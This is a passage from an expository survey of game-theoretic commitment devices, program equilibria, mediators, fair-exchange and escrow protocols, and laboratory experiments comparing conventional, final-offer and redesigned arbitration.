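The simplest cooperating program cooperates if the two programs' texts are identical and defects otherwise. If Ann and Bob both submit it, both get 2. If Bob submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 0. The program avoids circular reasoning because it only compares text and doesn't have to predict what the other program will do. Tennenholtz proves a folk theorem for such programs too, though Kalai and colleagues note that it covers a smaller range of payoffs, because the programs randomise separately and so can't share a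 lottery. In one of their games, the best equal result from his programs is 3⅛ each, while a joint lottery gives 5 each.

The weakness of the simple program is that it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If Bob's version contains an extra space or a differently named variable, both programs defect even though he meant the same thing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Two developers working separately would be unlikely to write identical programs unless they had agreed on the text beforehand, and by then they would have done most of the bargaining.

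Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, replaces the comparison of texts with simulation. His program cooperates outright with a small probability *e*. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that choice. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. Every program above it in the chain copies that choice, so both cooperate. If *e* is 5 per cent, the chain is 20 steps long on average.

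The small chance *e* of unconditional cooperation ends the chain and selects cooperation from the two outcomes that matching promises allow, but a program that always defects can exploit it. With the payoffs above, such a program gets 7 with probability *e* and 0 otherwise, for an average of 7*e*, while mutual cooperation gives 2. Always defecting is therefore worse than cooperating if *e* is below about 29 per cent. At 5 per cent, it averages 0.35.

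Another approach makes cooperation depend on proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each needs proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *P* were provable, each would find the proof and cooperate, making *P* true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can prove *P*, and both programs cooperate.

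Proof and simulation can handle programs that are written differently, but neither works on every program. No general method can determine how an arbitrary program will behave, and a simulation may never finish. Lin and colleagues instead have language models interpret the other side's code, though the interpretation may be wrong.

### Mediators

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a different arrangement, in which a mediator follows a rule announced beforehand to act for the players who delegate to it. The mediator can't force anyone to delegate or control those who don't. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma above. Their mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone.

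| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | −5, 7 | −5, 7 |
| Ann defects | 7, −5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ann delegates | 7, −5 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Ann never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and if Bob delegates too, she gets 2 instead of 0. It is therefore a mediated equilibrium for both players to delegate, meaning that the mediator's rule makes everyone willing to delegate. It is still an equilibrium for both to defect, just as it is for all the households to refuse to pledge, but either player can try delegating at no risk.

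The mediator's rule determines the outcome, so the parties must agree on a mediator or accept one someone else designed. Agreeing is easiest when the parties are in the same position. According to Ivanov and colleagues, Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in symmetric games some mediator can always achieve the highest total payoff in equilibrium. In asymmetric games, a rule that suits one party may be bad for the other, and they can compete over which mediator to use.

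A mediator can also help in the game of chicken at the one-lane bridge, where each driver gets 6 if both swerve. Suppose the mediator swerves for both drivers if both delegate, and goes straight for a driver who delegates alone. If Ann knows Bob has delegated, she gets 6 by delegating, 2 by swerving on her own and 0 by going straight, so she no longer gains by throwing out her steering wheel. But if she throws it out before Bob delegates, he gets 0 by delegating and 2 by swerving himself, so he swerves and she gets 7. The mediator protects Bob only if he delegates, and Ann learns that he has, before she commits.

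With more than two parties, a group may refuse to delegate, and a mediator may be unable to punish it. In *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, Peleg and Procaccia give an example with five voters and four candidates. Two voters rank candidate *a* first. The other three each have a different favourite, but all rank *a* last. If everyone votes honestly, *a* wins with two votes. A mediator can deter a single voter from voting tactically by threatening to cast the other four votes for that voter's least favourite candidate. But if the three who dislike *a* all switch to *b*, the mediator has only two votes left and can't change the result. Peleg and Procaccia therefore design voting rules under which a mediator can deter groups as well. For some of these rules the mediator must see how the defectors voted, while for others it only needs to see who they are.

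The parties also have to trust the mediator to follow its rule. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) warns that a mediator who sees the parties' plans can profit from them. For example, in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer who has read all the bids can insert a fake one just below the highest. The researchers, most of whom work for blockchain organisations, favour replacing mediators with cryptographic systems, but they also describe how the operators who order transactions on blockchains exploit the same kind of knowledge.

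### Disclosing private information on conditions

The results so far assume that the parties know each other's payoffs. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extended the folk theorem to parties with private information, but only for outcomes in which nobody would gain by misreporting that information. Myerson and Satterthwaite had shown that this requirement can make some worthwhile trades impossible.

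*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) removes the requirement by letting devices disclose private facts as well as choose actions. A party can disclose the truth or stay silent, but it can't lie. Its device reveals the facts only to parties whose devices meet its conditions.

They illustrate the need for conditions with two countries on the verge of war. To use invented figures, suppose the disputed territory is worth 100 and war would cost each country 10. Country B has an 80 per cent chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30 per cent chance if it is weak, so it expects either 70 or 20 from fighting. Country A can make one offer and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B is strong. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, and A gets 66 on average. If A offers 70, B always accepts, but A keeps only 30. So A offers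 20 and accepts some risk of war.

If B is strong, both countries would do better to agree to give B 75, which leaves A with 25 instead of the 10 it expects from war. B could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences. A could then offer 70 and attack the weak point, leaving B worse off than if it had fought. B therefore refuses inspection, and the countries go to war.

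A conditional device solves this problem. B's device admits the inspectors only if A's device binds A to offer a strong B 75 and not to exploit the weak point. More generally, if all the parties submit the agreed devices, these disclose all the parties' information and carry out the agreed actions. If one party submits something else, the others share their information with each other but not with that party, and punish the deviator.

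DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support every outcome that gives each party at least what it could expect under punishment, including every efficient one. The devices also allow trades that a buyer and a seller would otherwise miss. A buyer with a value of 0.8 and a seller with a cost of 0.6 fail to trade in the linear sealed-bid equilibrium, but they could disclose both figures and trade at 0.7. This works only if they can prove the figures. Inspectors can verify how many soldiers an army has, but a buyer may have no way to prove what a good is worth to her.

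The scheme needs no mediator, apart from a shared source of random numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton also build a version from programs that are based on Oesterheld's and don't have to be exact copies of each other. Sharing a program's code may reveal the secrets it is supposed to protect, so one of their suggestions is to put copies of the agents in a sealed computing environment, where they can inspect each other and report only the disclosures and actions that the devices permit. This removes the mediator's discretion, but both sides must still trust the environment and whoever built it. The theorem also doesn't specify which efficient outcome the parties should choose, and DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that systems with different views of what is fair may fail to cooperate.

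### Verification and timing

The arrangements rest on different assumptions about what the parties can check and when they commit.

| Arrangement | What someone must be able to verify | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification threshold or assurance contract | How many have pledged, and whether they perform once the pledges bind | Pledges may come one after another |
| Devices of Kalai and colleagues | Which device the other side chose, and that it controls the other side's action | Each side chooses before seeing the other's device |
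| Tennenholtz's programs | The text of the other program, and that it controls the other side's action | Both sides submit at the same time |
| Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediator | Who has delegated, and that the mediator follows its rule | Each side decides before seeing the other's decision |
| DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices | The other side's device, and the private facts it discloses | Both sides submit at the same time, each knowing its own private facts |

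In practice, it may be hard to establish that a particular program controls what a party does. Sun and colleagues describe two methods. A cryptographic proof can show that a computation ran as promised, but in 2023 this made models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 10 to 20 times slower to run. The less demanding method is to watch for violations and penalise them, but this fails when a party can gain more from a single violation than it loses from the penalty. Economists have also disagreed about commitment devices that the other side can't observe. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1985 argument that secret instructions to an agent could not really change an equilibrium, and a 1993 argument that they sometimes could.

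Cryptography can also remove the need to commit simultaneously. Suppose Ann and Bob agree to settle who gets an indivisible item by each writing down 1 or 2. Ann gets it if the numbers match, and Bob gets it if they differ. Whoever saw the other's number first could choose the winner, so both must use sealed envelopes. Kalai and colleagues suggest that each could instead publish a very large number made by multiplying either two or three primes. Nobody else can feasibly tell which, but the person who made the number can prove it later by revealing the factors. Ann and Bob can therefore publish at different times without either gaining an advantage. But if Bob reveals his factors first, Ann will know who won and may refuse to reveal hers, so the contract also needs a default outcome in case a party stays silent.

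## Proofs about fair exchange: what escrow does that two parties cannot do alone

Ann and Bob could publish their disguised numbers at different times, but nothing made Ann reveal hers once Bob had revealed his. The same problem arises whenever two people swap things over a network. Computer scientists have proved that two parties who distrust each other can't guarantee a fair exchange on their own. Most substitutes for a third party relax one of that proof's assumptions.

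### Why one side is always exposed

Micali's *Fair Electronic Exchange with Invisible Trusted Parties* uses a house sale to illustrate the problem. Suppose Ann signs a contract to sell her house to Bob and sends it to him, but he doesn't reply. If she sells to somebody else, Bob may produce a countersigned copy and claim the house. A clause that voids the contract unless Bob signs within 24 hours doesn't help, because he can say that he returned it in time and that Ann is pretending not to have received it.

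*Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, sets three requirements for a protocol (an agreed sequence of messages). First, if both sides follow the protocol, want the exchange and offer what they described, each gets the other's item. Second, for anyone who follows it, the protocol eventually ends in either success or cancellation. Third, if one side cheats, no honest party gains or loses anything valuable. The first requirement rules out a protocol in which nobody ever sends anything, which would satisfy the other two.

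Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi proved in 1980 that no protocol between two parties alone can meet all three. Before the first message, neither Ann nor Bob has the other's item, and after a successful exchange both do. Each message travels in one direction, so only the recipient learns anything from it. One of them must therefore be the first to receive enough to obtain the other's item. Suppose it is Bob. Ann did not have enough before she sent that message, and she learned nothing by sending it, so if Bob stops now, he can obtain her item and she still cannot obtain his.

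Adding messages doesn't help, because a longer protocol also has a first message of this kind. Encryption doesn't help either, because Ann and Bob can safely exchange encrypted items, but one of them then has to send a key first.

In 1999, Pagnia and Gärtner gave another proof, showing that a solution to fair exchange would also solve consensus, the problem of getting several computers to agree on one value when some may crash. Computer scientists already knew that consensus can be impossible when messages may take arbitrarily long. In *Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus*, Orzan and Torabi Dashti (2008) found that neither problem is harder than the other for computers that fail only by crashing, although many had come to believe that fair exchange was generally harder. Some aids for detecting crashes make fair exchange possible but not consensus, and others do the reverse.

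The impossibility result assumes that receiving only part of an item is useless and that nobody can take an item back after delivery. It also assumes that the protocol has a fixed length and uses no randomness, that either side can stop at any point without penalty, and that even a small risk of unfairness is unacceptable.

Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange is impossible without a participant whom everyone trusts beforehand, even in a synchronous system, where messages arrive within a known time. Synchronised clocks don't solve the problem because Bob can stay silent at the agreed moment and still receive what Ann sends.

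Anyone who claims to achieve fair exchange between two parties alone must therefore have relaxed an assumption or brought in a third party under another name. Pagnia and colleagues reviewed protocols that replace the third party with a public noticeboard or existing Internet infrastructure, and concluded that these still need a trusted authority to resolve conflicts. Other protocols promise only "weak fairness", which means a cheated party gets evidence to show a court. The court is then the third party, and a lawsuit may be expensive and its outcome uncertain.

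### Escrow step by step

In an escrow, Ann and Bob each tell a third party what they expect to receive, and then both deposit their items. The third party checks each item against what its recipient expects. If both match, it sends Ann's item to Bob and Bob's to Ann. If either item fails the check, or either side cancels before the third party has sent anything, it returns each deposit to its owner. Iran and the United States used an escrow in their 1981 hostage settlement.

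The third party can't send both items at exactly the same time, so Bob may still receive his before Ann receives hers. But Bob can no longer stop the exchange at that point. Only the third party could, and it has no stake in the deal. If an item is lost, the third party sends it again.

Ann and Bob must trust the third party to follow the announced rule and not conspire with either of them. According to Pagnia and colleagues, this usually means trusting the experts who inspected its software and hardware. The third party must also remain available. Pagnia and colleagues conjecture that it must at least keep permanent records and be able to answer every request eventually, even after a crash. Some protocols reduce the trust required by hiding the items from the third party or letting Ann and Bob detect certain kinds of misconduct.

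The third party must also be able to check the items, which is often difficult. It can easily verify digital money or a digital signature, but not a promise that a program offers "high performance". It can confirm that an identity card is genuine, but Bob may have deposited somebody else's.

Letting the parties write their own tests creates further risks. Ann could supply a program that sends Bob's item to her and then reports that the item failed. If Bob sees that her program only searches a text for certain keywords, he can paste those words into a worthless document. The third party can offer a fixed menu of tests, or run the parties' programs in a sealed environment that blocks outgoing messages. But a sealed program can't contact a bank to check whether someone has already spent a digital coin.

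A third party that takes part in every exchange is also costly. Micali notes that it must operate day and night, handle everyone's traffic, keep proof of each transaction for years and insure itself against errors. He holds patents on protocols that use the third party less, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison.

### Sealed offers without a keeper

For sealed bids, a third party may only need to keep the envelopes closed until both have arrived, and a hash function can do that instead. The function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Anyone can compute the string from the text, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or find two texts that produce the same string.

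Suppose Ann wants to bid 62 for something Bob is selling. She writes down the bid, her name and a long random number, and publishes the hash of the whole text. Bob does the same with his asking price of 58. Once both hashes are public, Ann and Bob reveal their original texts, and each recomputes the hash of the other's text to check that it matches the published one.

Ann can't change her bid after publishing the hash, because she can't find another text that matches it. The random number prevents Bob from hashing every plausible price until he finds hers. Her name prevents him from passing off her hash, and later her text, as his own.

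As with the disguised numbers, whoever reveals last may refuse. Suppose the rules set the price at 60, halfway between the offers, and Ann reveals first. She is now committed, but if another buyer has meanwhile offered Bob 70, he gains 10 by staying silent. He has also learned that Ann was willing to pay 62, which he can use against her if they negotiate again.

A default outcome for silence works well when the parties are deciding who gets an indivisible item, because the rule can award the item to the side that did not go silent. In a sale, however, cancelling the deal may suit Bob. Each side can instead put down a deposit that it forfeits if it withdraws. Bob's deposit would have to exceed 10 in this example, but when the parties set the amount, they may not know how much either could gain by withdrawing.

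Somebody also has to hold the deposits and establish who withdrew, since Bob may claim that he revealed his price and Ann ignored it. This is easier than ordinary escrow because the holder only has to check whether a text arrived by the deadline and matches its hash, not judge the goods. An automated public ledger could do it, but Ann and Bob would then depend on the ledger as their third party.

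### Exchanging in small pieces

Another approach keeps either side from getting far ahead. In gradual release, Ann and Bob first exchange encrypted signatures and then reveal the keys one bit at a time. Suppose each key has 128 bits, and Bob stops when he lacks 27 bits of Ann's key and she lacks 28 bits of his. Ann has about 268 million possible keys to try and Bob has half as many, so both can find the missing bits by computer search.

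This is fair only if their computers are about equally fast. Suppose Bob stops when each still lacks 60 bits. If Ann can test a billion keys a second, she may need 36 years to try them all. If Bob's computer is a thousand times faster, he needs less than two weeks. Pagnia and colleagues point out that even with equal computers, neither side knows whether the other will finish the search, so one may end up with a signed contract and the other without.

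Other protocols leave the outcome partly to chance. With *n* rounds, they reduce the probability that only one side gets what it wants to about 1/*n*, so reaching one in a thousand takes about a thousand rounds. Pagnia and colleagues consider these protocols impractical because they require contracts of a special form or unusual guarantees about the network.

Goods and payments can also change hands in instalments, as in Schelling's proposal for the two gifts to the Red Cross. *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1995) analyses when this works without enforcement. At every step, each side must gain more from continuing than from leaving with what it has already received.

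Suppose Bob sells Ann ten units at a price of 8 per unit. Each unit costs him 6 and is worth 10 to her. If he delivers everything first, she can save 80 by leaving without paying. If she pays after each delivery, she can never take more than one unit without paying. When the first unit arrives, she still has 80 to pay in total and expects goods worth another 90, so she continues.

But after the seventh unit, she would have 32 left to pay and only 30 worth of goods left to receive, so she would leave. Bob can foresee this, so he will not deliver the seventh unit. Ann then has no reason to pay for the sixth, so he will not deliver that one either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier unit, so the exchange never starts.

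The exchange works if Ann would lose more than 8 in some other way by vanishing, such as through lost future business. If they divide the same goods into a hundred parts, a loss of just over 0.80 is enough. Instalments therefore make a large exchange possible when little reputation is at stake, but the threat of some loss outside the exchange is still necessary.

In *Unenforced E-commerce transactions* (1997), Sandholm recommended this method for parties who can't identify each other or go to court. Such parties may have little reputation to lose, so their instalments would have to be very small. He later included a planner for anonymous exchanges in eMediator, an experimental commerce server.

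The method also requires goods that the parties can divide, and some things, such as a signature on a contract, have no useful parts to deliver separately. Dividing goods into smaller parts puts less at risk but requires more messages. If the value of one part depends on which others have arrived, computing a safe order can take impractically long.

### Calling the third party only when needed

In an optimistic protocol, Ann and Bob deal directly with each other, and either can call in a third party if something goes wrong. For example, in Micali's protocol for certified email, Ann wants a signed receipt for a message, and Bob wants to read the message if he gives her one.

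Ann encrypts the message, together with both their names, so that only an electronic post office can open it, and sends the result to Bob. He can't read it, but he signs it and returns his signature as a receipt. Ann then sends him the readable message. If both are honest, they finish in three steps without involving the post office.

If Ann takes the receipt and sends nothing, Bob forwards the encrypted message and his signature to the post office. The post office decrypts the message for him and sends the receipt to Ann, so Bob can't skip giving her a receipt by going straight to the post office. Ann can still send Bob a meaningless message, but her receipt will only show that he received that message.

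Ann still gets what she wants before Bob does, but he already has what he needs to get his side from the post office. This works only if the third party can produce an item when its owner refuses to hand it over, or can cancel the other side's item, as a bank can reverse a payment. For digital signatures, Asokan, Shoup and Waidner's *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* uses encryption that lets the recipient verify that the third party could recover the promised signature. Something that nobody can copy, replace or recall is much harder to exchange this way.

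The parties must also decide how long to wait before turning to the third party. Asokan and colleagues observe that earlier optimistic protocols relied on fixed deadlines. A long deadline could leave one side waiting to learn the outcome, while a short one exposed the other to being cheated. Their protocol lets either side go to the third party at any time and force a fair ending. Asokan and colleagues assume that the third party is honest and that both sides can eventually reach it.

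In a typical arrangement of this kind, the third party acts on the first valid request it receives. If Ann asks to cancel before Bob asks to complete the exchange, the third party records the cancellation and refuses Bob's later request. If Bob asks first, it completes the exchange for both. The two sides can therefore race to reach the third party.

Having several third parties could reduce dependence on any one of them, but they would have to coordinate. Otherwise Ann could get a cancellation from one while Bob got her signature from another. *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010) reports that dividing the role fails if the arbiters don't communicate.

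### What waiting gives the other side

*Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, by Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, proves that contract-signing protocols that are fair, optimistic and timely have an unavoidable weakness. A protocol is timely if each side can always reach a definite end without waiting for the other to cooperate.

Under any such protocol, a party that waits before calling the third party will at some point give its opponent the advantage of deciding alone whether to complete or cancel the contract. The result is still fair in the technical sense, because either both sides get the contract or neither does.

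The paper's example is a stockbroker who offers a buyer shares at a fixed price. She sends her signed commitment to sell, and he returns his commitment to buy. He then waits for her to finish the exchange, to avoid the cost or delay of involving the third party. While he waits, he can't use the money for anything else.

While the buyer waits, the broker looks for a customer who will sell her the shares at the agreed price or less. If she finds one, she completes the sale. If she doesn't, she falsely tells the third party that the buyer never replied, and cancels. Suppose the agreed price is 100 and she is equally likely to find the shares at 97 or 103. She completes the sale only at 97, so having the choice is worth 1.50 to her on average. The longer the buyer is likely to wait, the more time she has to find a profitable match.

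The proof shows why no cleverer protocol could avoid this. Near the start of the exchange, the buyer cannot obtain a contract, even with the third party's help. Timeliness requires that the broker be able to end the exchange at this stage. Fairness prevents her from getting a contract when the buyer cannot get one, so she can only end the exchange by cancelling it.

At some later point, she must send the first message that gives the buyer any chance of getting a contract. Because she sends it to him and not to the third party, she can still cancel unless he acts first, which he does not do because he is waiting. She can also complete the contract by continuing as normal.

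The theorem applies whichever side starts the exchange, so sending the first message would not help the buyer. He could go to the third party immediately, but then he would lose the savings that make an optimistic protocol attractive. Waiting a shorter time would reduce the broker's opportunity but not remove it.

Chadha and colleagues conclude that the best available protection is "abuse-freeness", which means the party with the advantage can't prove it to an outsider. Without this protection, the broker could show another customer the buyer's commitment to negotiate a better price. Some protocols prevent this with signatures that convince only the intended recipient. The broker can still choose whether the sale goes through, but she can't prove to the other customer that the buyer is even taking part.

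## Laboratory experiments on arbitration, sealed bids and conditional pledges

Economists have tested arbitration, sealed bids and conditional pledges by paying people, mostly students, to bargain under them. These experiments are needed because mathematics can show whether an exchange protocol is fair, but not whether people will settle.

### Conventional and final-offer arbitration

In the earliest experiments on arbitration, subjects acted out a negotiation, and the results tended to favour final-offer arbitration. But the experiments didn't control the arbitrators' decisions, so a difference in dispute rates might have come from the arbitrators rather than the rules.

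*An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990) replaced the arbitrator with random draws from a fixed distribution of "fair" awards. The draw became the award under conventional arbitration and determined which offer won under final-offer arbitration. Bargainers therefore faced the same underlying uncertainty under both rules.

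Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration, although the usual argument for it is that it reduces them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024) found that the dispute rate was 10 percentage points higher under final-offer arbitration. Disputes were much rarer when there was no arbitrator and a pair that disagreed lost the whole sum. They were also rarer under conventional arbitration when the awards varied more.

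Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, pointed out a possible flaw in the information subjects received. Those in the conventional treatment had seen a list of 100 past draws, while those in the final-offer treatment had seen pairs of past offers and which offer in each pair won. The second list did not show the most extreme draws, so subjects who saw it may have thought the arbitrator was more predictable than he was, and so had less reason to avoid arbitration.

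Dickinson gave everyone the same list in a new experiment with 48 pairs of students, mostly in their first two years at Utah State University. In each of 20 two-minute rounds, a pair bargained over a number by computer, exchanging only numerical offers. A higher number earned one student more and the other less. They were dividing $2 each round, with 500 giving an equal split, but neither knew the other's payoffs. The simulated arbitrator's preferred number averaged 500, with a standard deviation of 60.

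Disputes were again rarest without arbitration, when disagreement left both students with nothing, and they were less common under conventional than under final-offer arbitration. But dispute rates under the two kinds of arbitration differed by only 5 to 7 percentage points across this experiment and a later one by Dickinson, according to Dorobiala and colleagues. The difference was statistically significant in a simple regression (p = 0.04), but not after Dickinson controlled for each pair's history and characteristics (p = 0.24).

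Kritikos found the opposite. About 10 per cent of his subjects' negotiations failed without arbitration, and one in three failed with conventional arbitration. Final-offer arbitration raised the failure rate only slightly and roughly doubled the share of equal splits, to 80 per cent. His subjects could evidently tell what an equal split was. Dickinson had made this hard by keeping payoffs private and suggesting a different target range to each student, so that pairs would not simply halve the money. Final-offer arbitration may therefore work better when both sides can see an obvious compromise.

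The simulated arbitrators also never split the difference, a habit that Stevens designed final-offer arbitration to correct. A random draw does not depend on the offers, so an extreme demand cannot move the award. These experiments may therefore make conventional arbitration look better than it is in practice. Dorobiala and colleagues acknowledge that the two procedures would be more alike if real awards responded to offers. However, Dickinson cites Farber's argument that arbitrators may only appear to split the difference, because the parties place their offers on either side of the award they expect.

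### Talks before or after the final offers

In the experiments by Ashenfelter and colleagues and by Dickinson, the two sides finished bargaining before they submitted final offers. Under the American Arbitration Association's default rules, however, the parties exchange final offers two weeks before the hearing, which leaves them time to negotiate after the exchange.

Dorobiala and colleagues compared both orders with conventional arbitration, using 204 undergraduates at the University of Alabama. In each of 1,530 negotiations, a payer made a single settlement offer to a claimant whose case was either weak or strong. The arbitrator's preferred award lay between $0.50 and $3.00 in a weak case and between $2.50 and $5.00 in a strong one. The claimant knew which kind of case she had, while the payer knew only that one case in three was strong. If she refused the offer, each paid $0.75 for arbitration.

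| | Predicted dispute rate | Observed dispute rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional arbitration | 33% | 41% |
| Final-offer arbitration, talks before offers | 33% | 56% |
| Final-offer arbitration, talks after offers | 25% | 37% |

Final-offer arbitration did badly when the talks came first, largely because payers offered too little. Under conventional arbitration, a claimant with a weak case expects an award of $1.75 less the $0.75 fee, so she should accept anything above $1.00. Under final-offer arbitration, she can expect an average of $1.80 after the fee if she refuses to settle. The payer infers from her refusal that her case is strong and submits $2.50 to the arbitrator, while she submits $3.00. The arbitrator chooses the payer's offer 90 per cent of the time.

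The payer must therefore offer at least $1.80 to settle a weak case. But 27 per cent of payers' offers were between $1.00 and $1.79, and claimants with weak cases refused about two-thirds of these offers.

When the parties exchanged final offers first, the claimant's offer gave the payer some evidence of how strong her case was. In theory, claimants with strong cases ask for $5.00, and those with weak cases usually ask for $3.00 but sometimes bluff. In the experiment, 54 per cent of strong cases went to arbitration under this arrangement, compared with about 87 per cent under the other two.

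The difference of 4 percentage points between conventional arbitration and final-offer arbitration with later talks could easily be due to chance. In a companion experiment, where the claimant made the settlement demand, final-offer arbitration produced more disputes than conventional arbitration, by 10 points with earlier talks and by 6 with later ones. In both experiments, disputes were most common when the talks came first.

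Exchanging final offers before the talks is like committing simultaneously, except that the arbitrator will impose one of the offers if neither side yields. The parties then negotiate knowing the two possible awards, without the threat of deadlock.

### Redesigned arbitration

Final-offer arbitration leaves a gap between the two offers even in theory, and several researchers have proposed rules to close it. In 1986, Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill suggested combined arbitration. If the arbitrator's preferred award lies between the two offers, he must choose the offer closer to it. If it lies outside them, he imposes his preferred award.

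Suppose a union raises its demand by one unit under this rule. It gains that unit only if the arbitrator's preferred award lies between the midpoint of the two offers and the union's offer. But the midpoint also rises by half a unit, so the arbitrator now chooses the employer's offer in some cases where they would previously have chosen the union's. If preferred awards near the middle are most likely, the union loses more from these cases than it gains from the higher demand. The employer faces the same trade-off, so each side does better to concede until the offers meet.

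The students in Dickinson's experiment did not behave this way. Under combined arbitration, their final offers were no closer together than under final-offer arbitration, and they had at least as many disputes.

Dickinson (2005), in *Bargaining Outcomes with Double-Offer Arbitration*, tested double-offer arbitration, in which each side submits a primary and a secondary offer and the arbitrator scores each side's offers by a formula. In theory the two secondary offers should meet, which would settle the dispute. In the experiment, disputes were about as common as under conventional arbitration. Under conventional and final-offer arbitration, bargainers who had used the procedure were more likely to use it again, which critics call the "narcotic effect" of arbitration. Double-offer arbitration did not show this effect.

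According to *Alternative dispute resolution* (Dickinson, 2014), an earlier experiment by Gary Bolton and Elena Katok found that bargainers who had been through disputes became less likely to dispute again, but learned this more slowly when an arbitrator was available.

Amended final-offer arbitration has the best laboratory result of any redesign so far. The side closer to the arbitrator's view still wins, but the loser's distance from that view determines the award. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 100 and the arbitrator thinks Ann should get 60. Ann asks for 70 and Bob offers her 30. Ann wins because she is 10 away from the arbitrator's figure and Bob is 30 away, and she gets 60 plus Bob's 30, or 90. Ordinary final-offer arbitration would have given her 70. Her own demand affects only whether she wins, so she gains nothing from making it extreme, while Bob loses more the further his offer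 is from the arbitrator's figure.

Deck, Farmer and Zeng (2004), in *Amended Final Offer Arbitration is Promising*, tested this rule with 64 students. The students went through 15 rounds of compulsory arbitration, then 10 rounds in which they could bargain for a minute before arbitration. In those last 10 rounds, they settled 93 per cent of negotiations under the amended rule and 75 per cent under ordinary final-offer arbitration.

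Both rates are well above the roughly 50 per cent that Deck and colleagues describe as typical of laboratory arbitration. The compulsory rounds may have helped by showing students what to expect. The experiment did not include conventional arbitration, so it does not show whether the amended rule would also outperform it.

### Why so many negotiations end in arbitration

Dispute rates may have been high because disputes cost the bargainers little. In Dickinson's 2004 experiment, an arbitrated round still paid out the full $2, so a pair that disputed every time lost nothing between them, whereas without arbitration they would have lost the full $2 each round. Ashenfelter and colleagues found that people disputed less when disputes cost them more.

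A high dispute rate therefore need not be very wasteful, because an arbitrator can make disputes less damaging as well as more common. In the experiment by Dorobiala and colleagues, each dispute cost the pair $1.50 in fees, so the 41 per cent dispute rate under conventional arbitration wasted about 62 cents per negotiation, and the 56 per cent rate about 83 cents.

Bargainers lose little by disagreeing, but this doesn't explain why one kind of arbitration should produce more disputes than another, since an unbiased bargainer who doesn't mind risk expects the same average award from each. Attitudes to risk might explain it, because people who dislike risk should be keener to settle when awards are unpredictable, as they were in the experiment by Ashenfelter and colleagues. But final-offer arbitration could be either more or less risky than conventional arbitration, because it removes moderate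 awards, which adds risk, and also the most extreme ones, which reduces it.

Dickinson favours optimism as the explanation. In later experiments with thirty pairs, he asked the students what number they thought the arbitrator would consider fair. Those who wanted a low number expected 466 on average, and those who wanted a high one expected 524. With the payoffs in his 2004 experiment, two such students would together expect $2.29 from arbitration, so no settlement could give both what they expected from the $2 they had to share.

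Optimism explains some of the results better than others. Suppose the final offers are 425 and 575, and a student who wants a high number believes the arbitrator's preferred number averages 524. If she is right about how much it varies, she expects 524 under conventional arbitration, about 523 under final-offer arbitration and about 529 under combined arbitration. So she has a reason to hold out under combined arbitration, but no more reason to do so under final-offer than under conventional arbitration. This comparison would change if the offers were further apart, or if she thought the arbitrator was more predictable than he is.

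Those two offers are 2.5 standard deviations apart. Theory predicts that gap for final-offer arbitration, and the average gap was about the same in the experiments by Dickinson and by Ashenfelter and colleagues. The match may be a coincidence, however, because the students in Dickinson's experiment made similar offers under combined arbitration, where theory predicts no gap.

In his 2014 review, Dickinson concludes that optimism hinders settlement more than attitudes to risk do, although only one study had tested this by asking bargainers what award they expected. If so, better information might be a simpler remedy than a new kind of arbitration. Laboratory bargainers had fewer disputes when they received a non-binding recommendation, even if the later award did not depend on it.

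Small stakes make it hard to separate these explanations from indifference. Conceding 20 units in Dickinson's experiment cost a student ten cents, and Deck's students divided a sum worth one dollar. Larger stakes might make people more careful, or give them more reason to hold out.

The students also had no union members or shareholders to answer to, unlike many of the negotiators Schelling described. In both Dickinson's and Deck's experiments, bargainers could keep changing their offers until time ran out, so none could bind themselves first. The results show how often people settle under each procedure, but not how well the procedure would keep bargainers from racing to commit first.

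### Sealed bids with and without conversation

The subjects in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* roughly followed the linear equilibrium and captured a large part of the available gains, even though sealed bidding also has equilibria with little or no trade.

*Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) also reports support for the linear equilibrium under harder conditions, in two experiments where theory predicted offers far from the bargainers' true values. Over 50 rounds, individual buyers' and sellers' offers agreed well with a version of the equilibrium made of straight-line segments.

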